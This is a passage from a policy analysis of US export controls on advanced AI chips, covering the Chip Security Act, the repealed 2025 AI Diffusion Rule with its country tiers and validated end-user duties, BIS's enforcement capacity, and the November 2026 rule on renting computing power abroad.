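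The requirement is a duty that a seller has imposed on the recipient by contract, and Nvidia can enforce it by refusing to supply more chips, as it has done at least once. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, as The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported. Some weeks earlier, Huang had said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. Both statements can be true if Nvidia counted the installed chips but could not inspect others, in which case the count could not rule out diversion. Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China and was still investigating.

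Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Huang told the senators that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", and a reseller three sales away from Nvidia may never agree to install anything.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

A prohibited customer may be using a chip that has never moved. Exporters already collect a buyer's name, address and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would add the ultimate owners, the directors, the addresses of the data centres and a signed statement ruling out military use and weapons of mass destruction. The exporter would screen all of this against US sanctions and export-control lists, probably with commercial software that maps corporate ownership, and then file a form with BIS confirming the result. The software can miss an owner who is not in its database. The check also happens before the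 sale, so it cannot catch a company that later changes hands or finds a new customer.

Exporters have an interest in finding nothing wrong, so the proposal adds audits to these checks. An accredited auditor or approved software platform would prepare a report on each large customer in a standard format. A BIS computer system would compare the reports with licences and shipment records, flag any large buyer without a report, and pass high-risk cases to an official. Without the comparison with shipment records, an exporter might avoid an audit by not disclosing that a customer had crossed the reporting threshold.

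Finding out how the chips are used is even harder. An auditor can compare a customer's declared use with its business registration and annual reports, and might question why a small biology laboratory needs thousands of chips. The paper rates this check low because a front company can choose a line of business that explains its orders.

For rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers use their billing records and logs to calculate how much computing each large customer has used, in arithmetic operations, and report it twice a year:

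operations = chip's peak speed × share of that speed actually used × seconds × number of chips

A customer that ran 1,000 chips for 30 days, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, would perform about 10²⁴ operations. That is about a tenth of the 10²⁵ operations at which, according to Ansari, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The authors propose that providers pool information so that a customer could not stay below a reporting limit by splitting its work among them. They concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons design, may need too little computing to stand out.

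The total does not show what a customer was working on. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Researchers achieved this with cooperative data centres and have not systematically tested the software on customers trying to disguise their work. Recognising a training run also does not show whether the resulting model will forecast weather or guide missiles. Someone would have to inspect the customer's data and code to find that out, which is far more intrusive than any of the ten proposals.

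### What BIS can check with its own staff

BIS already runs end-use checks, before it grants a licence or after the goods have shipped. For a post-shipment verification, like the one in the Super Micro case, analysts pick a risky shipment and an export control officer visits the buyer. The result is favourable, unfavourable or "unverified". An unverified result means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer would not cooperate.

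BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. A 2025 bill, as copied on congress.wiki, gives a figure of more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries for the year before. These checks cover all kinds of controlled items, so only some involve AI chips.

BIS has few officers abroad to do these checks. Axios (2025) reported that it had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that it had 25 enforcement officials abroad and sought 65, though that count may include more than export control officers. Officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks, or roughly 65 checks each if there were 25 officers and 135 if there were 12. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological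 Edge* found that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region many of the alleged smuggling routes run through.

BIS may get more money in 2027. It has $235 million for fiscal 2026 and asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The bill summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. Kessler said the request would raise the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full amount would close the gap. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS's funding had already roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and that the bureau had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

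Checks also fail for reasons other than staffing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. BIS selected between 62 and 238 exports a year out of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 million, so even in the busiest year it chose only about one in 8,000. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's records. Of these, officers had never carried out 23, and for 13 others, analysts had failed to put companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the audit, partly because the case-tracking system could not alert anyone to overdue work. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations, which cost little to follow compared with posting officers abroad.

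Foreign governments can also hold up checks. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy that gave them 60 days to allow a check, after which it could begin to restrict the company due to be checked. By December it was finding China more receptive, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). The inspector general's figures are consistent with this. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the 2022 fiscal year to 238 in 2023, before falling to 174. Singapore has also been open to checks, as BIS's check on Megaspeed showed. China's response suggests that even an unfriendly government may admit inspectors when its companies would otherwise lose access to American goods.

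### Accredited private auditors

If BIS can't hire enough inspectors, it could license private ones. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it keep a list of accredited auditors, who would visit data centres, direct video walkthroughs, trace paperwork and review exporters' customer checks. They would use a standard template and upload their findings to a BIS system. Officials could then spend their time on suspicious cases. BIS could require an audit as a condition of an export licence, or an exporter could commission one voluntarily. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that first published the paper, has set out the scheme in a separate report. No accreditation system exists yet.

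Local auditors can read company registers in the local language and return to a site at short notice, which is harder for an officer who covers a whole region. But they would need BIS to securely share the relevant US export filings, which are confidential. Without those filings, an auditor has to rely on the company's own account of how many chips it received.

Auditors may want to please whoever hires them. In the Super Micro case, a manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and accreditation alone would not have prevented that. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, having a second firm repeat some inspections, and withdrawing accreditation from auditors who miss obvious problems. A recipient's government might object less to a private firm than to American officials, but it could still refuse entry, and the auditor would have no power to search anything.

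### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the department to study additional safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

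The Chip Security Act would let the department choose among several mechanisms, so it would not necessarily require tracking, despite its reputation as a chip-tracking bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination among the options. If the department chose location software, the duty would fall largely on the chipmaker, whereas audits would require the recipient to open its data centre.

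Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company with advance notice can move incriminating equipment before an auditor arrives. The objection is sound, but periodic audits can still be unannounced, and the department could require this when it writes the detailed rules. Rehman also thinks the deadline is too long. The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The requirement applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country, so chips already installed abroad might not be covered until someone next reexports or transfers them.

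The industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia staff reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds is better evidence that tracking is feasible than Foster's recollection, although software that works for willing customers may still fail against someone who tampers with it. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make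 tampering evident, since no chip can be made tamper-proof against every attacker.

Location checks also face a political objection. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for lawful sale in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Customers in any country might reasonably worry that if a chip reports its location to an American company, that company could one day control the chip too. According to Jacobs, Nvidia has responded with Fleet Intelligence by publishing the program's code, leaving installation to customers and giving the program no means of switching a chip off. These choices limit what Nvidia can do about a chip found in the wrong country, but a warning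 may be enough to start an investigation and stop the next shipment.

As of 4 December 2026, the Act is not yet law. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott had agreed the day before to include it in the annual defence bill, and that this was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. The sources said the text had changed very little, but the final version was not yet public. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

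## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: access in exchange for obligations

The Chip Security Act would add checks to sales that US law already allows. In its last months, the Biden administration tried a more ambitious approach, which offered buyers in most of the world large numbers of AI chips if they accepted security standards, reporting and inspections. Buyers who wanted more chips had to accept more of these obligations. The administration introduced a programme for approved data centres in October 2024 and a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Together they are the most complete recipient-side scheme for chips that any government has written, although BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

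### Approved data centres

A validated end user (VEU) is a recipient that BIS approves in advance, so its suppliers do not need a licence for each shipment. BIS already ran such a programme for companies in China and India, mostly in the semiconductor industry. In October 2024 it added Data Center VEU, open to any country for which AI chips then needed a licence, except those in Country Group D:5.

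The rule, as printed in the Federal Register (2024), required applicants to describe their owners, their dealings with governments and armed forces, and any ties to firms on US restricted lists. They had to name their current and potential customers, unless the law forbade this or circumstances were exceptional. They also had to explain why they needed the chips and how much computing power each use would take, and submit plans for guarding the building and the network, vetting staff, handling security incidents and keeping Chinese equipment out of the data centre.

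A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed each application, and BIS could attach conditions to an approval. BIS's examples of conditions included refusing access to people who work for countries of concern and not providing those countries with computing power above a set threshold. An approved data centre could therefore have had to limit its rentals two years before BIS made a general rule on them.

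Twice a year, an approved company had to report its stock of chips, the arrival date and recipient of each delivery, who its customers were, and what they used the computing power for. It also had to let US officials review its records on site. It could move chips within the country only between its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. BIS could suspend or revoke its approval. The company reported directly to BIS, whereas in the Super Micro case the buyer gave its evidence to the seller.

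The recipient's government also had to approach the Commerce and State departments and give assurances that the technology would be safe and secure. The rule did not prescribe wording for these assurances, so their content was left to negotiation. The committee also looked at the country's own export controls.

BIS expected only ten applications, few enough that officials could plausibly read every plan and visit every site. The January 2025 rule applied the same model to most of the world.

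### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States, with some exceptions. It also placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

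The most favoured group consisted of eighteen close partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places where the government had taken measures against diversion and companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Companies both located and headquartered in the group could generally buy chips without a licence once they had signed a certificate. The Berlin subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify, nor did an American company's data centre in Warsaw.

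For Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, the rule kept the existing presumption that BIS would refuse a licence.

Every other country was in between, from Poland and Switzerland to India, Brazil and Malaysia. Buyers there could get chips in several ways, and each way had its own limit. The rule sets the limits in TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The small-order exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year:

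26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips

The same division gives the other figures in this table.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | Main duties on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 | Sign a certificate; tell BIS on reaching the limit |
| Ordinary licence | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | Commit to a firm order; meet any licence conditions |
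| Ordinary licence, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 | The same, while its government commits to protect the chips |
| National VEU | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Security standards; half-yearly reports on stock and customers; on-site reviews |
| Universal VEU | A share of the company's own total | Depends on the company | Security standards; half-yearly stock reports; on-site reviews; location limits |

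The small-order exception applied its limit to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The chips had to go directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. Exporters had to tell BIS in advance about any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s. A smuggler could still have set up several companies with no visible connection to each other. Ten of them could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year without any of them exceeding its limit.

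### Caps and the incentive to accept duties

The national cap limited only the chips that BIS approved through ordinary licences. Chips belonging to national VEUs did not count toward it, and a country could have several national VEUs. In 2027, three of them could together have held 960,000 H100 equivalents in a country with a cap of 50,000. The cap therefore mainly restricted buyers that had not taken on the duties of a VEU. BIS wrote that it wanted the caps to encourage companies to qualify as VEUs.

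A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The increase allowed at most another 50,000 H100s, far fewer than a single company could gain by becoming a national VEU. A government would therefore have helped its industry more by getting its companies approved than by obtaining the higher cap, though BIS could also ask it for assurances before approving a national VEU. When BIS published the list of countries entitled to the higher cap, the list was empty.

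BIS set the national VEU limits about a year behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. An approved company in India could build a very large data centre but, if the forecast was right, would stay roughly one generation behind the frontier. The rule listed a limit for each quarter through 2026 and a single limit for 2027 so that companies could plan.

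To buy American chips, a VEU would have had to accept US rules on its suppliers, partners, investments and shareholders, as well as on physical security. It could have no ties, including joint research, to the armed forces and military intelligence services that US rules restrict. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Even if it was not an American company, it had to follow US limits on investing in certain foreign technology. It also had to report any stake held by investors from D:5 countries or Macau, unless the stake was below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

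In return, the January rule required less reporting on use. It required only a list of customers, and only from national VEUs, whereas the 2024 programme had required a description of how customers used the computing power. However, applicants for national VEU status were asked to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by measuring signal delay to nearby secure servers. Avellar and Grunewald later favoured this location check.

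### Location limits for a company with a million chips

The universal VEU was for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. One approval would let such a company build data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. It had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site. It also had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the favoured group, counting what its parent companies and subsidiaries owned, and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the group. An American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

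Suppose a company owns one million identical controlled chips:

- At least 750,000 have to be in the favoured group, which includes the United States.
- Up to 250,000 can be elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country. To place all 250,000, the company needs at least four countries, for example 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Malaysia and 40,000 in Poland.
- If the company is American, at least 500,000 have to be in the United States. If it has placed 250,000 outside the group, it can have at most 250,000 in places such as Germany and Japan.

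Because the limits are shares of a total, they also restrict how a company can grow. A company that has reached the 25% limit must add three chips inside the group for each one it adds outside. If it has reached the limit for a single country with 70,000 chips in India and wants 7,000 more there, its worldwide total has to grow by 100,000.

These limits were meant to keep most computing power on friendly territory, whoever the customers were, so they did not stop a customer in India from renting chips in Virginia.

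### The certificate against onward transfer

Companies in the favoured group had the easiest terms, but they too took on a duty that continued after delivery. Before the first shipment under their exception, the owner of the chips signed a one-time certificate. It agreed that, unless BIS gave permission, it would not:

- send or transfer the chips to any end use or end user that US rules prohibit;
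- transfer them to a company located or headquartered outside the favoured group, or with an ultimate parent headquartered outside it;
- rent out computing power to such a company for training a model covered by the rule's control on weights, which started at 10²⁶ operations.

A Dutch company that signed would have had to ask BIS before selling its old servers to a hospital in Prague, but it could have rented them to the hospital to read scans. It could also have rented them to a Chinese company for training a smaller model, provided that no other US prohibition applied, such as the one on support for weapons of mass destruction.

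The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed in the earlier example of reporting by cloud providers, reaching it would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Very few customers rent on that scale, so the certificate affected almost none of the rental market.

The rule's wording also left some doubt about what the provider had to know. Its introduction describes a promise not to rent out access "sufficient to train" a covered model, which would depend on the size of the cluster. The certificate covers access "for training" such a model, which depends on what the customer does. A provider can easily measure the size of a cluster, but to know the customer's purpose, it has to ask and then either trust the answer or examine the work.

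Exporters had to submit these certificates to BIS only when the owner was receiving a cumulative total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Below that level, they kept the certificates in their own files. The exception required no stock reports from the owner and no on-site reviews, so BIS would have relied on its ordinary end-use checks to discover a broken promise. The drafters chose this approach deliberately because they judged that the 18 partners posed little risk, although they acknowledged that theft and diversion could happen even in an allied country with strong export controls.

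### Objections to the caps and groups

In April 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked the Trump administration to rethink the rule. Its members stood to lose sales, but the rule's text supports several of its objections.

One concerned the equal caps, which gave Luxembourg and India 790 million TPP each, or roughly one H100 for every 14 people in Luxembourg and every 29,000 in India. Population is a poor guide to how many data centres a country needs, since many serve customers abroad, but the rule gave no other reason for treating the two countries alike. India's companies could have far exceeded the cap as national VEUs. The equal caps would have been hardest on Indian buyers that were too big for the small-order exception and too small to bear the cost of approval.

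The association also warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap. Suppliers would then apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to shut out competitors. BIS had foreseen some of this, so it required a firm purchase order with each application and generally limited licences to one year. These requirements would have discouraged speculative applications, but they would not have stopped a company with enough money from placing a real order for 50,000 chips.

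The choice of partners was the most awkward point diplomatically. BIS already had country groups for other controls, and the association saw no need for a new list. It complained that the favoured group left out more than twenty NATO allies, but the correct number is 19, since 13 of NATO's 32 members were in it, counting the United States. The list also divided the European Union, with ten member states in and 17 out. A company moving controlled servers from Germany to Poland would have faced an American permission requirement, even though both countries are in the EU's single market. The rule gave general criteria for the list but did not explain how Poland or the Czech Republic had failed to meet them.

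Cloud companies had mixed interests in the rule. TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, citing The Register, reported that chip designers and cloud platforms lobbied against it for months and warned that tight limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. The location limits would have constrained the largest American cloud companies' expansion abroad, but these companies were also the most likely to become universal VEUs. The association argued that this would create a "global oligopoly" at the expense of smaller providers. The national VEU weakens this objection, because it was open to local companies and by 2027 would have let one hold 320,000 H100 equivalents in a single country. A universal VEU would have needed more than 4.5 million chips worldwide before its 7% share reached that level. The paperwork and security costs would still have favoured big companies.

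The prediction about Chinese suppliers is harder to judge. The association pointed to Alibaba Cloud's expansion overseas and a Huawei data centre in Egypt. Both show that Chinese companies were competing for customers, but the reports dated from May 2024 and January 2025, too early to show any effect of the rule. BIS argued that nobody could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. That is a reason to expect leverage over the largest projects, but it applies less to a bank or a university that could manage with slower chips from another supplier. The association wanted a verifiable assessment of what foreign suppliers could offer, and the rule did not contain one.

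### Complexity and the cost of compliance

Much of the association's submission covered details that would have caused trouble in practice. It expected the small-order exception to become outdated quickly, because some members' chips had nearly quadrupled in TPP over two years. The exception would cover about 425 chips with four times the rating of an H100. These would do as much computing as 1,700 H100s, so the objection holds only if ordinary customers' needs also grow. They probably would, and the rule had no mechanism for raising the limit automatically.

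It also objected that the exception excluded sales through distributors. It argued that a supplier of data-centre equipment normally knows the end user, because it has to understand the intended use, the network and the power supply. The Super Micro charges weaken this argument, because the manufacturer in that case dealt with the buyer and its own auditors were still allegedly fooled. Selling through a distributor would have made checking even harder.

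Some of the complaints overstated the burden. The association wrote that the rule covered consumer products such as gaming chips. The rule did require licences for some of these, but BIS also expanded an existing exception to let most chips not designed or marketed for data centres go almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The association also feared that BIS would count the same chip repeatedly as it passed through factories in several countries. In its hypothetical example, chips totalling 0.9 million TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of the caps. However, shipments under a separate exception for manufacturing by private companies did not count toward the caps. This exception seems to deal with most such cases, although, as the association pointed out, it did not cover repair and refurbishment.

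The caps had another flaw that the association did not raise. Chips would stop counting toward a country's total in cases of "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale." That is fair for a burnt-out chip, but it would also let a country import a replacement for a lost chip without anyone having established where the original went.

The association doubted that BIS had the staff to run the scheme. BIS estimated that the rule would bring 800 more submissions, mostly paperwork that takes minutes or hours to fill in. Reviewing a VEU's security and ownership would take far longer, and BIS had few officers overseas to visit the sites. The drafters never replied directly. They had published their reasons three months earlier and promised only to review the limits each year. By April a new administration was in charge.

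### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told the agency not to enforce it in the meantime. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said in a statement that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulatory requirements and undermined diplomatic relations. These reasons match the industry's main complaints. Nextgov's headline was premature because BIS had not yet taken the legal steps to rescind the rule.

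In its published agenda for 2025, BIS planned to rescind parts of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework. BIS sent a final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The withdrawal notice did not include a reason.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then vote to overturn them. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to Pillsbury, another law firm, GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, because the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. But it found that the instruction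 not to enforce the rule was a rule under the Act. BIS had not submitted that instruction to Congress.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 and replaced it with a rule on renting computing power abroad. For about a year and a half before that, the regulations required licences, but BIS did not enforce those requirements. A company selling chips to Poland in that period relied on an announcement that BIS would not enforce them, which the government could have reversed faster than it could have written a new rule.

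### Lessons from a scheme that never ran

Since BIS never enforced the licence requirement, there are no figures on how many companies would have accepted the duties, how many governments would have given assurances, or how much diversion the scheme would have stopped. No countries were listed for higher caps, but this is weak evidence of how willing governments were, because they had only four months before BIS abandoned the scheme.

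If prosecutors are right about the rush of Super Micro servers to China in the spring of 2025, people involved in diversion expected the newly announced licence requirement to hinder them and used the notice period to ship more. BIS had delayed compliance so that honest companies could study the rule and comment on it. A future rule could reduce the rush by limiting very large orders immediately and delaying the other requirements.

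Under the rule's small-order exception, the buyer in that case could have bought at most 3,400 H100s in two years. Its $2.5 billion of purchases would clearly have exceeded that limit, since 3,400 chips for that sum would be over $700,000 each. It would therefore have needed a licence or VEU status, and a US official would have had to approve either one before the chips were delivered. The official might have believed the forged leases, as others allegedly did. But a VEU would also have had to name its customers, report its stock to BIS and show how it could verify where its chips were.

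The repeal shows that recipients' duties depend on the licence requirement behind them, because VEU status is valuable only where a buyer would otherwise need a licence and might not get one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a data centre in Malaysia or Poland could buy chips without becoming a VEU, so it had no commercial reason to accept the reports and inspections. A company that had already replaced its Chinese networking equipment to qualify would have spent the money for nothing. Foreign companies may now wait to see whether a new scheme survives a change of administration before they invest in meeting its terms.

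A published schedule lets every buyer see what it would have to do and how many chips it would get. The Trump administration's aims suggested that it would instead negotiate with governments individually. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* anticipated that new chip restrictions might give Washington leverage in bilateral talks on trade and other matters. In those talks, the United States could demand more of a particular government than the AI Diffusion Rule did, or accept less in return for something unrelated to chips.

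## The November 2026 rule on renting computing power abroad

The Trump administration eventually wrote a general rule on AI chips. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and deals mainly with rented computing power, which the AI Diffusion Rule had restricted only for very large training runs. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The centre's operator needs one if it starts serving such customers on that scale after the chips arrive.

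BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. It announced the rule on 15 November, and companies had to comply four days later, but shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. That left little time for a rush like the one prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case.

### How Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy

*Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese AI company iFlytek gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and third-party rentals. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports a more recent discovery of Nvidia's B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom. The article did not say where the data centre was, so the chips could have been rented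 or smuggled. The two examples show that Chinese companies could access restricted chips, but not how much computing power they obtained.

Trade figures suggest that the practice took place on a large scale. In a commentary on the rule, National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips. It attributes this to data centres built to sell computing power to China, but accepts that smugglers probably diverted some of the chips. Import totals don't show how many chips were smuggled, how many went into data centres serving China, and how many went into data centres for other customers. But a Chinese company had little reason to smuggle a server if it could rent the same one openly, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" around the chip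 controls.

BIS had given companies good reason to think that renting was lawful. It first said in a January 2009 opinion, and confirmed in 2014, that the EAR did not cover computing power provided as a service, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Similarly, BIS did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export if the foreigner neither downloaded the program nor received any code.

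BIS's May 2025 guidance addressed renting only indirectly. Suppliers were to collect attestations about AI training from cloud companies, and the guidance warned about training for weapons or military intelligence. It also advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. The guidance did not clearly cover a Chinese company training a shopping assistant on rented chips in Johor, although the cloud provider might have refused to sign the attestation.

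### What triggers the licence requirement

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. It applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close allies, when they provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a covered company. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. No licence exceptions apply at present.

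BIS will consider applications case by case, whereas it applies a presumption of denial to direct sales of the same chips to these companies. It could therefore let a Chinese company rent chips that it would not let the company buy. The difference makes some sense, since a provider can still cut off a customer's access to rented chips.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips a covered company can rent:

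12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 H100s stay just below the threshold and 758 exceed it. National Law Review did the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 (95 eight-chip servers) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
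| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

These are small numbers for an industry that builds data centres with tens of thousands of chips. At roughly 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 757 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the size of the sites that BIS singled out in May 2025. At the chip speed and efficiency assumed in the earlier examples, they would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule's certificate began to restrict rentals. A customer below the new threshold can therefore train a useful model, but not one near the frontier.

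TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much hardware a customer can use at once but not for how long. On its face, the rule allows a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s for three years without a licence but requires one to rent 800 for a weekend.

It is also unclear whose use counts towards the total. WilmerHale says BIS adds up the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, whereas Katten says the limit applies to computing power supplied to a single covered company. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at the same site, the rule requires a licence only under WilmerHale's reading.

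BIS counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several of its own buildings. Linked data centres are sites networked, physically or digitally, so that they share resources and workloads and work as a single whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies with several sites to consider whether to keep the computing power for covered customers separate from the rest.

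Using a middleman doesn't avoid the control either, because it covers computing power provided "to or for" a covered company. Holland & Knight report that BIS applies this to a customer from any other country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. So if a Paris start-up rents 1,000 H100s and supplies its model to a bank in Shanghai, the company that sells chips to the data centre it rents from could need a licence.

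### Checking the customer's customers

Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter can usually rely on what its customer says if it sees no red flag. But a supplier to a foreign data centre must now obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, and be able to give it to BIS, to show that it did not know of a prohibited use. The information must include whether people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

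The check on ownership and control goes further than the trigger, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, a Chinese company might sell its Singapore subsidiary to its founder. The subsidiary would no longer have a Chinese parent, but a supplier that asked who controlled it would still find a connection to China.

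If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This removes one of the main advantages to suppliers of not asking. It could also affect honest operators, because some will have promised their customers confidentiality, and others will rent through resellers that don't disclose who is using the machines.

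As in the Super Micro case, the evidence still goes to the seller. The new rule abolished the Data Center VEU programme, which included regular reports to BIS, and Section 744.24 has no equivalent reports. Officials may therefore see a data centre's customer checks only when they ask for them.

### When the customers change after delivery

The rule also restricts the recipient after delivery. If an operator starts renting more than the threshold to covered companies, BIS treats the change of end use as an in-country transfer, even though the chips do not move. The owner, the operator or another party responsible for the transfer must then get a licence. The requirement applies to companies that had no part in importing the chips, and to American companies that run data centres abroad.

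According to a second National Law Review article on the rule (2026), anyone shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. The supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. The recipient doesn't have to sign anything or agree to inspections, so the arrangement is much lighter than VEU status, but the warning makes it harder for an operator to claim it didn't know the rules.

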